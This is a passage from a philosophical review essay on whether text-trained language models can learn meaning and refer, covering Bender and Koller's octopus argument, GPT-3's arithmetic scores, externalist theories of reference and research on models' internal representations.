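A text-only model is trained on a huge number of expressions (e) but none of the communicative intents (i) behind them. Bender and Koller hold that a learner needs some access to the world outside language to work out those intents, because it has to guess at an intent and then check the guess. A small child who hears "bear gone" just as a toy bear disappears can connect the sounds with the event. Bender and Koller argue that a program trained only on text has nothing to connect the words with, so it can't learn M, the relation between expressions and intents, and therefore can't understand.

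This argument rests on a definition of meaning as a link between words and something outside language, and on the claim that text carries too little information for a learner to work out those links. No test score can refute the definition, but the claim could turn out to be false, and most of the dispute since 2020 has been about that claim.

### The octopus and the Java programs

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A writes. O then cuts B's connection and answers A in B's place.

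At first the conversation is small talk, and O does well. In the slides from Bender and Koller's conference talk, which Bender's department at the University of Washington later reused in the class *Neural language models* (2023), A admires a sunset and gets the reply that it is like a lava lamp. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what a coconut is and can't build the catapult or see what might go wrong with it. It can still reply "Cool idea! Great job!", and A may well be pleased. Bender and Koller argue that A, as an active listener, has supplied the meaning that O's reply lacked.

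Finally a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help, so praise is no longer a useful reply. B would picture the scene and think about what a person can do with sticks, while O has only the patterns of which words tend to follow which to go on. For the talk, Bender and Koller took O's lines from GPT-2. Given a prompt in which A had only a stick and asked what to do, GPT-2 produced "The bear is chasing me!" and, on another try, "You're not going to get away with this!"

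In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine training any language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers store their work. The training data includes the text of the programs but nothing from running them. The model is then asked to execute a program, perhaps one from its training data, and give the output. Bender and Koller agree that this is unfair, because the training data lacks the meaning of the code, which for Java is what the machine is supposed to do. This example is in some ways better than the first, because it involves no intentions or feelings to argue about and the model's answer can be checked against the program's output.

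### The Chinese Room

The octopus thought experiment resembles a much older one, the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle described in 1980. A man who reads no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the ones the rules prescribe and passes them back, and the people outside take him for a fluent reader. Searle concluded that the man understands no Chinese, however good his answers are, and that the same is true of a computer running a program.

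Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, groups Searle with Bender and Koller because they all see a strict barrier between human and machine understanding. But Searle allowed that the machine could behave perfectly, while Bender and Koller wrote that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, a blog post from two weeks after the conference, traces this difference to learning. On his reading, Bender and Koller hold that if a learning system behaved perfectly, its training data must have contained meaning as well as form. In Searle's story, somebody who knew Chinese presumably wrote the rule book, whereas Bender and Koller's octopus, O, has to work out its own rules from the messages on the cable.

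Bender and Koller's argument is more useful than Searle's to anyone studying real programs, because a conversation with a machine could count as evidence against theirs but not against his.

### Three plus five

Bender and Koller made their most checkable claim in an appendix. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and printed five continuations, none of them a correct answer. They argued that doing sums requires interpreting language into a world outside it, in this case arithmetic, so the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

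They presented the paper on 7 July 2020. Brown and colleagues had published GPT-3's arithmetic scores in May. They had generated 2,000 random problems of each kind and counted an answer as right only if it matched exactly. These are the scores with several worked examples in the prompt:

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 100% | 98.9% |
| Three | 80.2% | 94.2% |
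| Four | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| Five | 9–10% | 9–10% |

GPT-3 also got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right when the prompt included examples, and 19.8% when it didn't. These problems are much harder than adding three and five.

GPT-3 had not simply looked up the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's mistakes also tended to be the kind a schoolchild makes, such as forgetting to carry a 1. But the steep fall in accuracy from three digits to four suggests that it had learned something less consistent than the rule people learn at school. The fall may be partly due to the way GPT-3 divides text into tokens, which splits long numbers awkwardly. Gwern Branwen's page on GPT-3 reports that writing the numbers in a different format greatly improved its arithmetic.

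GPT-3 was a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense, so the claim was wrong. Testing GPT-2 was understandable, since conference papers take months to appear, but it was a mistake to generalize from GPT-2 to any pure language model. The ability came with size, which a test on one small model couldn't have revealed. Even the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got two-digit sums right only about half the time.

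*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) is a short paper on teaching this debate to undergraduates. Guerzhoy takes the failed prediction as a sign that nobody understands very well what stops a system from learning about the world through observation alone. The paper compares the octopus to an astronomer. Astronomers couldn't touch the planets, so they built theories, many of them wrong, from recorded positions, and preferred simpler theories when several fit the data. Kepler relied heavily on Tycho Brahe's measurements. An octopus might likewise consider every theory of the world above the water that fits the messages and settle on the simplest.

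The comparison helps answer the claim about information, because it shows that a learner can learn a lot about something without interacting with it. It is weaker as an answer to the whole argument. Kepler knew what a planet was and what it meant for one to be in a certain part of the sky, so he already knew what his numbers referred to, while the octopus has to discover that the messages are about anything.

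Bender and Koller could reply that GPT-3 manipulates numerals correctly without connecting them to numbers. That may be true, but saying so would mean abandoning the appendix's premise that getting the sum right requires that connection. They could also argue, more convincingly, that arithmetic is unusual. The rules for rearranging numerals match the behaviour of numbers exactly, which is why pocket calculators work. The word "bear" has no such correspondence to a bear, so success with sums is weak evidence about whether text can teach a program to cope with one.

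### What the bear was for

Branwen also ran Bender and Koller's prompts on GPT-3. According to Michael, it got the arithmetic right, and with some coaxing it gave sensible advice about the bear. Many people thought this settled the matter.

Michael replied that the octopus scenarios illustrate the thesis and were never meant as a diagnostic test of it. Bender and Koller infer that some test will expose O because it hasn't learned meaning, rather than inferring from a failed test that it hasn't. Their claim about "some test" is also weak, since O could pass any particular test and still fail another. Bender made a similar point in the conference's online chat, from which Michael quotes. For her, the story was meant to show what was missing from the octopus's input, and whether it could actually fool A didn't matter much. Questions such as whether B might also be useless in a bear attack therefore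 miss the point.

Michael notes that the reply also applies to Bender and Koller's own evidence. O is tested on imitating B, which is what it learned to do, whereas GPT-2 learned to imitate web pages and was then tested on helping somebody with a bear. As with the shoe question, a line of dialogue from a story was a reasonable continuation, so GPT-2's silly replies don't show that it failed at its training task. Michael adds that even a program that had somehow copied a human being atom for atom would fail a test of whether the web text it predicted was factual.

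The successful bear advice didn't impress him much either. Branwen had worked on the prompt until GPT-3 produced something like the National Park Service's leaflet on wildlife, which was almost certainly in its training data. But the bear was supposed to be new to O. Bender and Koller were interested in how B would deal with a situation that neither islander had met before, by imagining what A could do next.

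His complaint about the coaxing no longer applies, because instruction-tuned chatbots give advice on holding off a bear with two sticks at the first attempt. The complaint about recall still stands, and asking more questions about bears can't resolve it. The web is full of advice about bears, so a good reply may show only that the model was trained on some of it.

Critics can also make their claims impossible to refute, and Michael tells a story that shows how. The Winograd Schema Challenge is a test in which a program has to say what a pronoun stands for in sentences where only common sense can decide. At a symposium in 2015, someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the people who proposed it, what would follow if a statistical program passed. She answered that the challenge would then not be the test its designers had thought it was. Programs later scored above 90%, and researchers did find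 flaws that had made the sentences easier than intended, so she was right. But if a critic gives that answer about every test, no evidence can count against the critic's view. The prediction that a text-only system will fail a "sufficiently sensitive" test makes this easy to do, since anyone can call a test insensitive once a program has passed it.

### What the web contains

GPT-3 trained on text from all over the web, while O had only the messages two people wrote to each other. Bender and Koller considered whether a large enough corpus might make up for the lack of access to the world by including nearly every situation. They answered that people constantly form new intents as their lives change, so a program would have to memorise infinitely many exchanges. This is a good argument against memorising, but it doesn't apply to a program that finds general rules, as GPT-3 had at least partly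 done for addition.

Web text may not even be pure form. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, in which programmers state what a piece of code should produce so that the computer can check it. Suppose a function called `twice` doubles a number, and a test contains `assertEquals(twice(4), 8)`. In training, a model that has read as far as the comma has to predict what comes next, and the best way to do that is to work out what `twice` does to 4, which amounts to running the program.

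Bender and Koller answered this objection in their paper. They accepted that a learner might get the meaning of Java from unit tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, which would give it "partial grounding" beyond the form. Michael thinks very little equipment is needed. A model trained to predict the next token only has to learn that in these lines the second value depends on the function and its input, and its training is meant to teach such dependencies. Other parts of the code also help. For example, programmers nearly always pick out an item in a list with a number no larger than the list's length, which gives evidence of how the numbers behave.

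Michael has the stronger argument here, but it doesn't show that a model could learn everything about Java from unit tests. As he says, programmers choose which cases to test, and a learner can't always separate their habits from the behaviour of the language. If they mostly test small whole numbers, a wrong rule that works for small whole numbers will look as good as the right one. Moore cites a mathematical argument by William Merrill and colleagues that such statements don't provide enough examples to learn meaning from form. So unit tests undermine the claim that form carries no usable signal about what programs do, but they don't show that it carries enough to learn what programs mean.

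A printed sum such as "48 plus 76 is 124" works like a unit test, because it puts an expression next to its value. If Bender and Koller count such sums as partial grounding, then GPT-3's training data was full of grounding, and their thesis doesn't apply to it or to any other model trained on ordinary web text. If they count the sums as form instead, they have to accept that GPT-3 learned to add from form.

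### How small a foothold would do

Michael extends the octopus story to colour. In this version, O has worked out from the messages where every colour word lies on three scales (light to dark, warm to cool, and strong to washed out) but doesn't know what the scales are. It climbs out of the sea, finds A and asks to see something light, something dark, and so on. After six demonstrations it can use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael thinks the only reasonable conclusion is that O learned the word partly underwater and partly on land.

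Suppose there are 500 colour words and 500 colours, one for each word. With no information, O could match them in 500 × 499 × 498 × … × 1 ways, a number 1,135 digits long. Once O has the three scales, it needs to know only which scale is which (6 possibilities) and which way round each one runs (2 × 2 × 2, or 8), which leaves 6 × 8 = 48 possible matchings. The text can't narrow these down to one, so Bender and Koller are right that something is missing, but the text has removed nearly all of the uncertainty.

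The calculation assumes that O can already see colours and expects words to line up with them. Michael notes that hidden Markov models, a standard statistical tool for inferring unseen causes from their effects, also need starting assumptions. Somebody who counts umbrellas each day but never sees the weather can infer that there are two sorts of day and how often one follows the other, but only if they first assume that there are hidden states which behave in roughly this way. Michael answers that every learning system begins with some assumptions, and that these could be very general, such as that text tends to follow the order of events, and might be part of the octopus's DNA.

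Bender accepted some of this. She wrote in the chat that language is full of structure and that a system with a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle get a long way, though she didn't say that such systems existed or that it would be easy. The remaining disagreement was largely about how much a system needs besides form. Her claim that no meaning comes from form alone is compatible with form providing almost everything except the toe hold. That version of the claim is much less dramatic, and engineers can meet it by adding a little of something besides text.

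### Models that learn from more than text

OpenAI's instruction tuning used people's rankings of the model's replies, which carry information about what a person wanted, and later models also learned from images. Bender and Koller's thesis covers neither kind of training, because it is about learning from form alone. Moore notes that Bender and Koller allow for meaning in models that connect words with images. Their talk ended by recommending that researchers build tasks that tie language to reality or interaction, so that models would not have to learn from form alone. In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruno and Hupkes (2024) describe a field that is still divided. Some researchers reject the thesis, while others argue that at least some language models get a training signal that goes beyond form.

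This limits what recent successes can show. The models that passed the San Diego Turing tests and those that now solve research-level mathematics all had further training after learning to predict text. A defender of the thesis can consistently say that this further training supplied the missing link. But it can be tiny compared with the original training, as it was for InstructGPT. If so little was enough to provide a grasp of meaning, most of that grasp must have come from the text, as in the colour example. If it wasn't enough, then a system without meaning can hold a convincing conversation for a quarter of an hour, and Bender and Koller's test has to be more sensitive than such a conversation.

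Bender kept the argument as it was. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the University of Washington class used the 2020 slides, with their claim that any system trained only on linguistic form "cannot in principle learn meaning". The Java example on those slides includes the stipulation that the model gets the code with "no understanding of what unit tests mean". This would rule out the route that Michael described two weeks after the talk. It protects the conclusion, but a developer can't make a network ignore a pattern in its training text by stipulation, so the thought experiment describes a learner less capable than the ones people build.

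### What would count against the rest

The prediction about sums was false, and the prediction about bears no longer describes how chatbots behave. The definition of meaning still stands, because it never depended on either. The stuffy office example tests the definition by itself. Novels and advice columns are full of people who remark on the heat because they want a window opened, and a text-only model can learn to continue "It's warm in here" with an offer to open one. That looks like recovering i from e. Bender and Koller would answer that the model has only linked some words to other words about windows, not to actual windows. No reply the model could type would show otherwise, so conversational evidence can't refute their position here, just as it can't refute Searle's.

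Moore rejects the definition for roughly this reason, and denies that the meaning of words is separate from the way people use them. For Moore, a system understands words when they produce an internal state similar enough to the one the speaker intended. Reliable answers are necessary for understanding but don't prove it, since a person can blurt out a correct answer without thinking. On this view, whether a model understands depends on what happens inside the network, which researchers can investigate. Others instead dispute the definition by arguing that words can refer to things because of their history in a community, even if the speaker has never seen those things.

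The claim about information is easier to test, at least in principle. Researchers could remove everything about some subject from a corpus, train a model only to predict the remaining text, and then give it a problem in that subject that it could solve only by combining what it had read about other things. The octopus had to deal with the bear under these conditions, but GPT-3 was never tested this way. Michael suggested something close to this in 2020, a test of how well a system generalises from limited or controlled training data, though he added that nobody was sure how to build one. Repeated success would show that text contains enough information for a model to deal with new situations, and Bender and Koller's case would then rest only on their definition of meaning. Repeated failure, in models large enough to do well on other subjects, would be the first good behavioural evidence in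 their favour, and much stronger than five bad answers from GPT-2.

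## Do a language model's words refer to anything?

Bender and Koller assumed that words get their meaning from links to something outside language. Philosophers have argued for over a century about one such link, reference, which is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. In the July 2020 symposium by Zimmermann and colleagues, David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 does many things that would require understanding in a person, but that it "never really connects its words to perception and action". He asked, without answering, whether a purely verbal system could understand happiness or anger. Justin Khoo wrote in the same symposium that bots speak "only in the sense that parrots do", because they have no communicative intentions and don't know what thoughts their symbols express.

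In the same symposium, Amanda Askell asked whether a model must be able to refer to the world to understand language. Researchers still disagreed two years later. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language processing researchers, about half of whom thought a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### How a name reaches its bearer

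Suppose a model prints "Aristotle taught Alexander the Great". For the sentence to be true, something has to connect the name "Aristotle" to the Greek philosopher who died in 322 BC. Philosophers have offered three main accounts of this connection.

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held that a name refers to whoever fits a description the speaker associates with it, such as "the pupil of Plato who taught Alexander". *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) applies their theories to language models and finds that whether a model's words have meaning depends on how the theories are interpreted. If meaning is only reference, a text-only model's words are meaningless unless something else gives them reference indirectly.

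Saul Kripke argued against the description account in lectures published in 1980. Suppose a student's only belief about Aristotle is that he wrote the *Republic*, which was Plato's work. The description account implies that her "Aristotle" refers to Plato and that her belief is true, when she clearly has a false belief about Aristotle. Kripke proposed that a chain of use connects a name to its bearer. People who knew Aristotle as a baby named him, others learned the name from them, and copyists, translators and teachers passed it on to the student, who doesn't need to know anything about the chain.

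Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words like "water". He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about their liquids, yet "water" referred to a different liquid on each planet. Putnam added that many people can't tell an elm from a beech but still refer to elms with "elm", because they defer to people who can. This is externalism about meaning, the view that what a word refers to depends on history and community as well as the speaker's mind.

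On the remaining account, a name refers to whomever the speaker means by it. If a woman names her cat after Aristotle, the name has a chain of use going back to ancient Greece, but when she shouts "Aristotle!" at the back door, she means the cat.

| What fixes the reference | When a model prints "Aristotle" |
|---|---|
| A description the speaker has in mind | The model can supply descriptions, but only in more words that need referents of their own |
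| A chain of use leading back to the bearer | The training text is part of that chain, so the name may refer to Aristotle whatever the model knows about him |
| The speaker's intention | The name refers to him only if the model can mean somebody by it |

### Inheriting names from the training text

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen, both at New York University, argued in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) that models' words can refer through such chains. They adapt an example from Putnam in which ants at a picnic happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Meanwhile, a friend, Luke, texts the same sentence. Kurt Gödel proved it, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, while the ants have said nothing.

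Luke's only source is a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. He has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, so neither experience nor accurate belief can explain how he differs from the ants. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that he differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano.

A model could train on the article and produce the same sentence. The usual objection to saying that the model's words refer is that it has received only form, which doesn't determine what a word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms in the training text have histories, and that these histories fix what a word refers to even for somebody who knows nothing about them. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. That depends on whether a model belongs to the linguistic community, and they take its ordinary-looking conversation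 as some evidence that it does.

They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano, although he has had no more contact with the outside world than a language model. The example counts against any argument that reference requires perception of the thing named. It is less helpful for deciding whether models refer, because Izzy is a human who wants to get out, and readers may trust his words for that reason.

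Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history alone can't fix its reference. To explain why "water" refers to one thing and not another, an externalist has to find a difference between the two in the word's history. That history can rule out XYZ, which nobody on Earth has ever come across, but not oxygen, which was in every sample of water that anyone ever pointed to. Deferring to chemists doesn't help, since they use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment. Names have the same problem. Whoever first called the baby Aristotle was also looking at his nose, so the name's history alone can't explain why it refers to him and not to his nose.

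The problem is real, but it affects everyone's words, so it is a weak reason to single out a machine's. If the first people to use the name meant the whole child and not just his nose, they settled what it referred to more than two thousand years before it reached a computer. A model might inherit that reference, provided it met whatever conditions apply to inheriting a name.

### Intentions, parrots and new names

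As Ostertag points out, Kripke did require that a person who learns a name "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference" as the person he heard it from. The woman with the cat has no such intention, so her chain breaks. If models can't form that intention either, the names they use don't refer, on Kripke's theory.

Mandelkern and Linzen expected this objection. They argue that the intention can't involve explicit thoughts about reference or speech communities, since small children refer to things without having any. It could be an implicit readiness to use the word as others do, and they leave open whether models have that. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that even if externalists show that reference doesn't require knowledge of a thing's nature, it may still require an intention to refer, since a speaker can have that intention without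 the knowledge. That is correct, and anyone who goes straight from Kripke to the conclusion that machines refer has skipped the question of intention.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Millière and Buckner survey philosophers' attempts to supply this intention or do without it. Koch argues that a model's design can stand in for the intention, because its makers built it to reproduce the patterns in its training text, which keeps its use of a name in line with earlier use. Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on reference. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald explore the idea that a model resembles a library, whose contents get their meaning from the people who wrote them.

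Khoo's parrot is a harder test for these views than the ants because the parrot, unlike an ant trail, has a historical connection to Aristotle, having learned his name from its owner. If mechanical repetition is enough, the parrot's squawk refers to Aristotle. That sounds absurd, but it is easier to accept given Kripke's distinction between what a word refers to and what a speaker refers to by using it. A recording of somebody saying "Aristotle" contains a word that refers to Aristotle, though the tape itself does not refer to anyone by playing it. Mandelkern and Linzen's claim is only about words, while Khoo's was about speakers, so both can be true. When Khoo denied that bots know what thoughts their symbols express, he even seemed to assume that the symbols express some.

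Inheritance can't explain every case, because a model can draw a picture with keyboard characters and invent a name for one part of it, and that name has no earlier use to inherit. Two replies attribute to the model something that libraries lack. Millière and Buckner report that Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model really has beliefs and intentions if the most workable explanation of its behaviour credits it with them. Pepp suggests that a model has a more basic ability to have an object in mind.

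### Doubts about reference itself

Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy, who study language and the brain, gave the most direct reply to the externalists in *On the referential capacity of language models*. They hold that words themselves never refer to anything. People use words to refer, through mental structures that connect language with the world, and language models lack these structures. Baggio and Murphy also argue that an account based on chains of use fits names and words for natural kinds but very little else. It is hard to say what a chain of use for "democracy" or "love" would lead back to, or what place a model's "here" picks out.

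They also ask what would follow if a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences wrote as well as any other model. They think the answer is obvious, presumably that nothing would follow about reference. But an externalist can agree. The ant-trail model's "Aristotle" would have no history going back to Aristotle, and on the externalist view this would distinguish it from a model trained on human writing.

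Baggio and Murphy face a bigger difficulty because they want readers to be able to check what models write. They observe that if the name in a machine-written biography of Peano refers to nobody, its mistakes are mistakes only on a reader's interpretation. The same would be true of the errors counted in the hallucination rates that testing firms publish. To avoid this, they suggest that a model's text can be about electrons, for example, even though the model can't refer to them. This would let people keep checking, but it concedes much of what Mandelkern and Linzen wanted, because a text can hardly be about Aristotle and get him wrong unless something in it picks him out.

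In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) avoid the issue by denying that meaning depends on reference. People can understand "perpetual motion machine", for example, though no such machine exists. They argue that meaning comes from conceptual role, the way a concept connects with other concepts. People use these connections whenever they write, so a model can learn them from text.

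This is persuasive for "justice" but less so for "Aristotle". People on Twin Earth draw the same inferences from "water" as people on Earth, but refer to something else. So conceptual role could explain how a model reasons with a name without explaining what makes the model's sentences true. Millière and Buckner add that the philosopher Ned Block, in an early version of the theory, required concepts to connect sensory input with behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any ordinary sense.

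*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that models are confined to a "quoted environment". They can process the sentence "Aristotle taught Alexander" but can't compare it with the facts. This is a serious limitation for claims about a living person or a cup on the table, but it matters much less for claims about Aristotle, because historians also check those mainly against other texts.

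### States inside the network

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, look at what goes on inside the model instead of at its words. They begin with a puzzle from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad about someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, which explains each unknown symbol only with other unknown symbols. The learner lacks grounding, which is whatever connects words or inner states to the things they are about. A language model seems to be in the same position, with numbers in place of Chinese symbols.

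They take two conditions from theories of how brains represent things. An inner state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because that information was useful. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution selected them for doing so. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and a neuron that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene. Smoke also carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent anything because it wasn't selected for that function.

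Text can meet the information condition because its writers interacted with the world. For selection, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training in which human raters reward truthful answers. GPT-3 had no such training in 2020, so their main argument doesn't cover it. They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough in limited domains, which could apply to GPT-3.

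*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the good objection that raters reward what they believe, which isn't always true. Many people think Aristotle said that we are what we repeatedly do, but the line comes from the American writer Will Durant, who was summarising him. If the raters make this mistake, training will favour states that track their opinion instead of the facts about Aristotle. Using careful raters who look things up reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Developers can avoid it by rewarding a model when its program runs or its proof passes a check, but then the states they select are about programs and proofs.

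### Cameras and robot arms

Chalmers thought engineers might overcome language models' limits in perception and action by coupling them to other mechanisms. Engineers have since done so. In a 2026 post looking back on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which are trained on images, language, and records of a robot's bodily states and movements. What Chalmers wrote about GPT-3 isn't true of these systems.

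They nevertheless hold that image input and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. In their paper they imagined implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict the recordings. The model would have far richer data than text, but it would still be predicting recordings. A language model that only passes commands to a separate robot controller also gains no new ability to refer. They think the newer robots are important because training selects inner states that help the robot act successfully, and selects them because they help. This also partly answers the objection about raters, since whether a gripper misses a cup doesn't depend on what anybody believes.

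None of this helps with "Aristotle". He has been dead for more than 2,300 years, and neither people nor robots can see him.

It doesn't answer Khoo either. As Mandelkern and Linzen remark, people will happily say that a robot arm intends to pick up a cup. But an arm can pick up a cup without trying to tell anyone anything, and a communicative intention is aimed at a hearer. Agents that send messages to get things done, such as asking a colleague for a missing file, come closer to having one. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) rejects this whole approach. It calls a model of the world, however sophisticated, "a representation without a practice", which has significance only through the people who interpret and use it. This is a conceptual claim, so building a better robot can't refute it.

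### Whether a model can assert anything

To assert something is to put it forward as true and take responsibility for it, which takes more than words that refer. When a recorded announcement at a station says that the 9.15 is late, the words refer to a train and may be false. But the loudspeaker has asserted nothing, and passengers who miss the train will complain to the railway company. Khoo considered a similar view of bots, that the person prompting a bot speaks through it as if through a megaphone. Unlike someone using a megaphone, though, a chatbot's user usually doesn't choose the words or know in advance what they will be.

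Recent papers give nearly every possible answer. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that literal meaning requires intentions that models lack. If that is right, models can't assert anything. According to Millière and Buckner, Borg holds that a model's sentences have their standard meanings because the model defers to the linguistic community. On this view, the model still lacks the intentionality of its own that agency or conscious understanding would require, so it would be much like the loudspeaker.

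Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, take the opposite view. They argue that systems like ChatGPT are full linguistic and cognitive agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, and such an agent could make assertions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) singles them out because most writers argue only that models have some particular mental capacity. Cappelen and Dever start from everyday descriptions of what the systems do, such as answering questions, and infer the knowledge, beliefs and intentions these activities normally involve. When critics object that models lack grounding or a body, Cappelen and Dever reply either that models do have it or that thinking doesn't require it. Their argument doesn't cover consciousness.

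The argument depends almost entirely on the everyday description it starts from, that bots answer questions. If answering a question involves meaning something by the reply, Khoo would deny that bots do it. If answering doesn't require meaning anything, nobody can infer an intention from the answer.

GPT-3 also fitted the description badly because it often continued a question instead of answering it. Askell noted in the symposium that if a user introduced herself as Sarah, who liked science, GPT-3 continued as Sarah and praised science, but if the user was Bob, who thought science was nonsense, it continued as Bob and criticized it. It is hard to say which view GPT-3 believed or was trying to communicate. Instruction-tuned chatbots reply to requests and keep a more consistent character, so Cappelen and Dever have a stronger case for ChatGPT than anyone could have made for GPT-3.

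### What philosophers could have known in 2020

The main ideas in these arguments were old by the time GPT-3 appeared. Putnam published his in 1975 and Kripke in 1980. Mandelkern and Linzen report that DeVault, Oved and Stone applied externalism to language software in 2006 and concluded that the words of existing systems didn't refer, but that those of later systems could in principle. In 2021 Cappelen and Dever published a book on the subject, *Making AI Intelligible*, though they thought the standard theories were too closely tailored to humans to apply to machines unchanged.

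Philosophers could already have seen in 2020 that a speaker can refer to things he has never perceived and knows hardly anything about, so it was premature to conclude from GPT-3's lack of senses that its words referred to nothing. Chalmers didn't draw that conclusion. He asked about understanding, and he described GPT-3 accurately. Khoo's point that bots don't know what their symbols express is weak as an argument about reference, since Luke refers to Peano though he hardly knows whom "Peano" names. For the same reason, even Marcus and Davis's complaint that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about" is compatible with externalism.

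Externalism is less of a problem for Bender and Koller. As Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge, Bender and Koller mainly argue that a model can't learn the relation between words and meanings from form, whereas externalists ask only whether the model's words have that relation to meanings. A program could output a name that refers to Aristotle without having learned anything about what names are for.

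Khoo's claim that GPT-3 has no communicative intentions is still defensible for the 2020 model, which would continue a request as readily as respond to it. But his argument isn't enough to extend the claim to an agent that asks a colleague for a file, waits for the reply and asks again if the wrong one arrives. He would also have to explain what a communicative intention requires beyond this sort of persistence, and why a machine couldn't have it.

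## Is it only statistics? What was found inside the models

Several of the 2020 authors thought they could tell what GPT-3 had learned from the way OpenAI trained it. It learned to predict words, they reasoned, so it knew only which words go together. Marcus and Davis put this most strongly in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, where they wrote that GPT-3 learns "correlations between words, and nothing more" and compared its writing to cutting and pasting. They granted that it could find word correlations consistent with grape juice being a drink, but denied that it had inferred that grape juice is a drink.

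In the symposium by Zimmermann and colleagues, Shevlin wrote that GPT-3's inner workings were "a world away" from those of humans or even animals. In the most abstract sense, he added, it wasn't all that different from the predictive text on a mobile phone. Chalmers agreed that the training was mindless, but he thought that predicting text really well takes some of the capacities of general intelligence and that GPT-3 was developing glimmers of them.

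### What the training task leaves open

The sceptical argument assumes that GPT-3 learned only by predicting text, and that a system which learns this way can pick up only correlations between words. The first assumption is correct, but the second is mistaken because the training task doesn't determine the method a system learns for doing it. A pupil marked only on the answers to sums, for example, may memorise the answers or learn to add.

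GPT-3 also differed in scale from the text predictors on phones. A simple text predictor counts how often each word has followed the few words before it. GPT-3 had about 50,000 different tokens, which makes 125 trillion possible sequences of three, over 400 times the 300 billion tokens it trained on. Most of those sequences are nonsense, but even sensible sequences of twenty tokens are usually new, so a table of counts has no entry for them. GPT-3 continued new sentences fluently, so it was generalising somehow. Nobody knew whether it generalised only over patterns of words or also over the things the words describe.

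One reader made roughly this objection in a long comment on the symposium. He was almost certainly Cameron Buckner, since he refers to Buckner's 2018 paper as his own. He complained that several contributors had called GPT-3's processing mindless without much argument. He accepted that the network's last layer produces "just" a prediction of the next word, but argued that earlier layers build dozens of other representations of every word in the text and of how the words are related. Critics had once dismissed image-recognition networks as "just statistics" too, but neuroscientists later compared their middle layers with the part of the primate brain that recognises objects and found similar features at similar depths.

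He thought GPT-3's output made it obvious that the network had rich inner representations. Marcus and Davis had drawn the opposite conclusion from output too, which weakened his case. He admitted that nobody would know whether GPT-3 used the same information as people until researchers learned to interpret its layers.

In their 2024 survey, Millière and Buckner named the redescription fallacy, the mistake of concluding that a model can't have some mental capacity because its operations are merely statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token predictions. A brain can be accurately described as cells exchanging chemicals, but that doesn't show that people can't think. The critic needs a further argument that a system fitting such a description can't also have the capacity. Bender and Koller offered one, so they don't commit the fallacy, even if their argument fails. Marcus and Davis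 are a mixed case, because they also relied on GPT-3's mistakes.

Pointing out the fallacy doesn't show that GPT-3 understood anything. Millière and Buckner suggest assuming that a model is a "Blockhead" and then looking for evidence against this. Blockhead is a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981, whose programmers have stored a good reply to anything a judge might ask. It talks like an intelligent adult, but most philosophers agree that it isn't intelligent, because it only looks up replies. If they are right, intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers, so researchers have to look inside the model.

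### Shanahan's case for caution

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (December 2022), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London argued that knowing which words are likely to come next is different from knowing a fact. For example, "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but there is no fact there to know. He also wrote that a bare model doesn't "really" know anything because at a fundamental level it only predicts sequences. That sentence looks like a plain case of the fallacy, but the argument around it is more careful.

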